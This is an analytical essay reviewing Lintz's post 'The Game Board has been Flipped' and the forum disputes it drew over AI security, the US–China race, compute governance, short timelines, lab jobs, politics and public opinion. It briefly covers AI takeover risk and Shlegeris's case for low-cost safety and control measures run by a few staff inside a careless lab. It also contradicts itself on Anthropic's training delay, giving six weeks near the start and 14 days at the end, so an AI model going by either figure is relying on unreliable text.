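One EA Forum reader asked for a more detailed analysis behind the first step, guessing that the government had secured private industries before, although cybersecurity might be different. Lintz had said that people should heavily discount plans that rely on the most demanding security standards if those were five or more years away. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. A leading lab evidently didn't think its security was good enough yet, which fits Lintz's claim but doesn't prove that theft is unavoidable.

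The fourth step depends partly on why China is close behind. If Chinese labs mostly copy American ones, they will soon run out of things to copy when the US slows down, so the US can delay for a fairly long time without losing its lead. If they would make the same progress alone, a six-month pause would erase a six-month US lead. Lintz thought it would be nice to know which was true, but doubted that anyone would ever be sure enough of the answer to reassure decision-makers.

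Whether the US could slow down alone also depends on how long the safety work takes, which Lintz doesn't estimate. Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which is easily enough for a six-week delay. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead is much shorter than that, so international coordination is probably necessary. Lifland's conclusion is close to Lintz's, and it follows if the work takes years, but if the work takes only a few months, the US might be able to do it alone.

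### A "small update" against compute governance

Compute governance means influencing AI through control of chips and data centers, for example by limiting which chips companies can sell to China. Lintz made a "small update" against it but still called it a very important lever. One reason was that export controls may not have time to take effect if AGI is close. The other was that DeepSeek had built an extremely powerful model with little computing power, so China might already have enough chips for AGI. Lintz thought it far less clear that China had enough for ASI.

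The update should probably be small, because some of Lintz's other observations support controls. DeepSeek itself had named computing power as a constraint. More computing power still produces a better model, so efficient methods may make chips more valuable. If running advanced AI takes a lot of inference compute, a shortage of chips could also hold China back after AGI, when it would want to run huge numbers of AI researchers.

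DeepSeek's efficiency may also have been less surprising than it looked. A LessWrong commenter estimated that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, had used computing power about 15 times as efficiently as OpenAI's older GPT-4o. But Amodei had claimed that efficiency grew about fourfold a year, and an Anthropic model released more than half a year before V3 was already at least four times as efficient as GPT-4o. The commenter considered V3 "somewhat 'on trend'" and thought other developers would soon have found most of its improvements anyway. V3 fits the trend only loosely, because at Amodei's rate efficiency would only double in half a year.

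An EA Forum reader objected to deprioritizing compute governance at all. DeepSeek's models at the time needed tens of thousands of chips, and the reader thought China would struggle to get the hundreds of thousands or millions that AGI would probably require eventually. In that case, export controls could still do a lot to keep several rivals from reaching AGI at about the same time.

The US does have far more chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Yet the Chinese models are only months behind, so Lintz was right that an advantage in chips doesn't guarantee a long lead. The advantage might matter more later. If China stole an American AGI and had a seventh as much computing power as the US, it could run only about a seventh as many copies.

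## What did Lintz advise people to do, and what did readers dispute?

*The Game Board has been Flipped* ends with two lists, one of strategies that now seem less likely to work and one of things that people worried about AI should do. Lintz calls these views "far more speculative" than the rest of the post, and he hadn't yet looked into them in depth. Most items get a line or two. The post drew more than 40 comments on the EA Forum, and much of the disagreement in them was about the advice.

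One reader asked whether the to-do list was in order of importance and, if so, whether Lintz would argue for that order. Lintz doesn't say in the post. The list starts with communications work, followed by jobs in labs and then work with the Trump administration.

### Should people plan for AGI within four years?

Lintz thought people should be able to explain how their current work could have an impact within a few years. Lintz argued that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could make that scenario a top priority, because it would happen sooner and preparing for it often takes little away from preparing for a longer timeline.

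Whether a 30% chance of AGI within four years is enough to justify focusing on that case depends on leverage, which is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a particular timeline is correct. Suppose that work aimed at the long case does one unit of good if AGI takes more than four years, and none if it comes sooner. Its expected value is 0.7 units. To match it, work that helps only in the short case has to do 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 units of good in that case. If that work also does half a unit of good in the long case, perhaps by training researchers who can move on to other problems, it only has to do about 1.2 units in the short case.

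Someone could also work on the short case for four years and switch to the long case if AGI hasn't arrived. If starting late means the long-case work achieves a fifth less, the short-case work only needs to do about half a unit of good. So Lintz's claim is plausible when the long-case work can wait, but much less so when it has to start early.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares scenarios in which AI is doing all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual argument for focusing on the earliest date is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the risk of AI taking over is higher. But later dates give people and money more time to accumulate. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, resources invested in growth would be worth 1.5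 to 2.4 times as much after four years.

Forethought's more original point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the surviving world is better. Two contributors estimated the chances that a world without an AI takeover would also avoid extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of collective judgment. On a scale where 1 is close to the best possible future, one contributor put the value of the future at 0.21 for the 2027 case and 0.27 for the 2035 case. The other put it at 0.044 and 0.068. Their estimates differ by a factor of four or five, but both are higher for the 2035 case, by about 30% and 50% respectively.

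This makes short-timeline work harder to justify. With a 30% chance of the 2027 case and a 70% chance of the 2035 case, someone's work would have to reduce takeover risk 3.0 to 3.6 times as much in the short case as in the long one, instead of 2.3 times. But the factor the contributors add matters more than their numbers, since they describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and think that estimates made on another day could favor the short case.

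Forethought says experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. It says funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because if AGI comes soon there will be more money than good ways to spend it. This complicates Lintz's suggestion that people make high-risk AI investments that would pay off massively on short timelines. The money might arrive when it's hardest to use, which is presumably why Lintz wanted the payoff to come as long before AGI as possible.

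A later EA Forum post on which timelines to act on adds that the answer can depend on how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely may see most of the danger in unusually short timelines and want to work on those, while someone who thinks it very likely may see most of the hope in long ones. The post gives movement building as an example of work that produces results only after years of growth, but Lintz includes mass movement building under the first item on a list written mainly with short timelines in mind.

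### Do safety-minded people change labs, or do labs change them?

Lintz argued for getting a job in a leading lab, predicting that labs will keep their best models to themselves, which would make it hard for outsiders to contribute to alignment. Labs are also relatively more influential if AGI is close, so even a small cultural shift toward caution could matter. Lintz was less sure about organizing inside labs for better safety measures, because the most conscientious people might lose their influential positions.

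Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected that lab researchers mostly seemed worse placed to do research than outsiders. Lintz replied that insiders would be valuable mostly around the time of AGI and in the period before ASI, when labs would be locked down. Lintz also thought Shlegeris's recent writing supported the advice, asking, "surely 11 people on the inside is better than 10?"

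Lintz was referring to *Ten people on the inside*, which Shlegeris published on the same day as Lintz's post. It describes a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and doesn't take misalignment seriously, but has ten employees who do. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and little political capital, so their safety measures have to use few resources and can't get in their colleagues' way. Shlegeris thought they could still substantially reduce the risk, particularly if outsiders developed techniques for them to use.

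Lintz and Shlegeris therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Shlegeris thought people somewhat overrate lab jobs but agreed that good work happens there. He wrote in a comment that he usually advised unhappy safety staff not to leave a company that had very few of them, but that one more person at Anthropic would make much less difference to whether it adopted reasonable safety techniques. Lintz's advice doesn't distinguish between labs in this way, and it probably should.

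Other commenters doubted that the ten could do much. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost anything useful would affect everyone else's workflow, and that the group would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power, though that would still be enough for some useful safety work. Another suggested that AI might let a company run its most advanced project with only a small trusted group. That would weaken Lintz's reply, because a lab that locks out outsiders might also lock out most of its safety staff.

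Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejected the advice altogether. Elmore saw "no meaningful path to impact" for a researcher at a lab. Elmore also objected that lab staff sign nondisclosure agreements, absorb their employer's values and make their friends reluctant to criticize the company. Elmore thought this had already happened with Anthropic, where many effective altruists work.

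While working on wild animal welfare, Elmore had considered a similar plan to place sympathetic people in US government agencies so that they could help when the time came. Elmore decided against it after some interviews and a look at historical cases. For labs, Elmore predicted that "generously" one researcher in ten would remain committed and succeed.

A reader replied that many effective altruists who took well-paid jobs to donate had kept their values, probably far more than 10%. The reader conceded that a finance company's goals may only differ from effective altruism's, whereas an AI company's plans might directly oppose them. Neither side had data. If ten people join and one stays committed, that person has to do more good than the other nine do harm, but if five stay committed, each only has to outweigh one colleague. The argument also depends on how much harm someone does after losing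 that commitment, which is probably not much for a junior engineer.

Whistleblowing may be the best argument for having insiders at AI labs. One reader came to favor having a few competent people in the major labs in case one of them had to warn of an immediate threat, but did not favor sending yet another researcher to Anthropic. Elmore agreed that such a warning would be very useful, but asked how the information would get out and still thought the risk to people's values was too high. Another commenter wondered whether lab employees could protect themselves by living well below their salaries, keeping friends outside the company and announcing in advance what would make them quit.

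Later events partly support both sides. METR's work at Anthropic is evidence that outsiders can contribute when a lab lets them in, though Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors get real access, people will have less reason to join a lab just to see what is going on.

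### Courting the right

Lintz thought many people in AI governance had been counting on another Democratic administration and would need to do more than adjust their plans slightly. He advised them to appeal to "a very different crowd," for which Fox News is the new *New York Times*, and to try to reach people like the podcaster Joe Rogan instead of building bridges with AI ethics researchers. He thought they also needed contacts in the Trump administration, where they had few if any allies, and proposals that fit the interests of Trump's faction or influential members of Congress.

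Lintz saw one advantage in Trump's return. If Trump wanted a binding treaty with China, he might be better placed to negotiate one, just as Richard Nixon's anti-communist record made it easier for Nixon to visit China.

The strategies that Lintz thought less likely to work were:

- working with the EU and the UK, because Trump was unlikely to copy European rules, and both were already scaling back their plans for fear of retaliation;
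- international agreements not designed with Trump in mind;
- a national law in the style of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models;
- appealing to the American left, at least in the near term.

Lintz warned against alienating the left, citing a 70% chance that the Democrats would win the House in 2026, a 20% chance that they would win the Senate and a 50% chance that they would win the presidency in 2028.

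Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Events with a 20% chance do happen, so this doesn't show that Lintz's odds were bad, but it does show how short the "near term" was. Anyone who gave up on Democrats in January 2025 will need them two years later. Still, Trump has vowed to veto the new Congress's bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so an AI law would need either Trump's support or many Republican votes.

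One EA Forum commenter warned against designing proposals around one faction's interests, because doing so "absolutely screws you if the tables turn again." The commenter thought this had already happened once, after people worried about AI risk worked with the ethics community on an executive order under Biden. The commenter thought people should instead argue in good faith for what they believe and point out where it matches a politician's existing concerns. The commenter also asked why Lintz had ruled out the ethics community as allies without mentioning people worried about jobs, whose concerns appeal more to the right.

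Lintz thought there was a reasonable chance of persuading Trump or other influential figures to take the risk seriously. Something like this has happened, though unevenly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026. Trump has been less consistent. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called AI risks a "hoax." In early November, according to Reuters, he didn't mind guardrails, but later that month Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the US opposes "any form of robust regulation."

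The administration's actions have gone further than its rhetoric. One of the new bills in Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If Bullock is right about the timing, a frightening model did more to change officials' minds than networking did. That fits Lintz's recommendation to demonstrate dangerous capabilities, although here the demonstration came from a lab developing its own product.

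The bills are also better evidence for the commenter's approach than for Lintz's. In July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill came out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

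In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might soon introduce an AI safety bill. Days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their bill.

By December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills are at least as ambitious as the kind of national legislation Lintz had downgraded.

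However, none of the three is law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lintz was too pessimistic about what politicians would propose, but he may still be right about what they will pass.

Lintz's advice about Europe looks worse. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American labs that sell in Europe have to take these powers into account whether or not Trump takes inspiration from them. But Lintz was partly right about the direction of diplomacy. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, international meetings have moved away from safety toward sovereignty, investment and adoption, though CSIS still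 sees signs of a consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks.

### How would public pressure work?

After the release of ChatGPT, Lintz had expected AI risk to become a permanent part of public debate. Famous scientists had signed an open letter about extinction, and newspapers had covered it. But by January 2025, the big stories about DeepSeek and Stargate barely mentioned safety. Lintz also thought the AI safety community had decisively lost the media battle in 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to reinstate him.

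As a remedy, Lintz proposed deliberately seeking coverage through well-known scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Lintz also wanted clear explanations of why people are worried, and stories about how things might go wrong. The last prominent examples for a general audience were the books *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0*. Lintz thought a good film about AI doom could matter a great deal.

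A reader asked what mass movements and public communication were supposed to achieve, and whether the idea was to agitate the public until a populist leader did something to appease them. It's a fair question, because Lintz had already observed that the public was concerned about AI and that nobody was making use of the concern, and raising more concern wouldn't obviously change that.

In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

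The effects of this concern are harder to see. Solender links the bipartisan moment in the Senate to panic about AI, which is roughly the mechanism the reader asked about. But MPR News attributes the midterm results to high prices, the Iran war and worries about corruption, and doesn't mention AI. People can tell a pollster that AI might kill everyone and still vote based on grocery prices. A movement could help by making politicians expect to lose votes over AI, but it would need a specific demand, and Lintz hadn't settled on one.

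### The remaining recommendations

Lintz's other suggestions got little discussion:

- Work out how to prevent people from using advanced AI to seize power.
- Investigate basic strategic questions, such as how long it will take to get from AGI to ASI and what a world with AGI would look like.
- Adopt AI tools for safety and governance work, and build organizations that can quickly take advantage of new ones.
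- Get governments to use "wise" AI advisors during the transition to advanced AI.

Some readers said more directly what to push for. One called for a pause in AI development and invited others to a demonstration at the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. On LessWrong, another proposed that the first lab to build an AI that could improve itself should share it with the other leading labs. All of them would then spend a year using it for alignment research instead of self-improvement. If AI made that research two to ten times as fast, the labs would complete two to ten years' worth of it in that year.

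A critic replied that this plan relied on the companies that had done the most to increase the danger, and preferred lobbying the US and UK governments to shut down or nationalize those companies. The closest thing so far to a shared year of alignment research is Anthropic's 14-day wait, which binds no other company.
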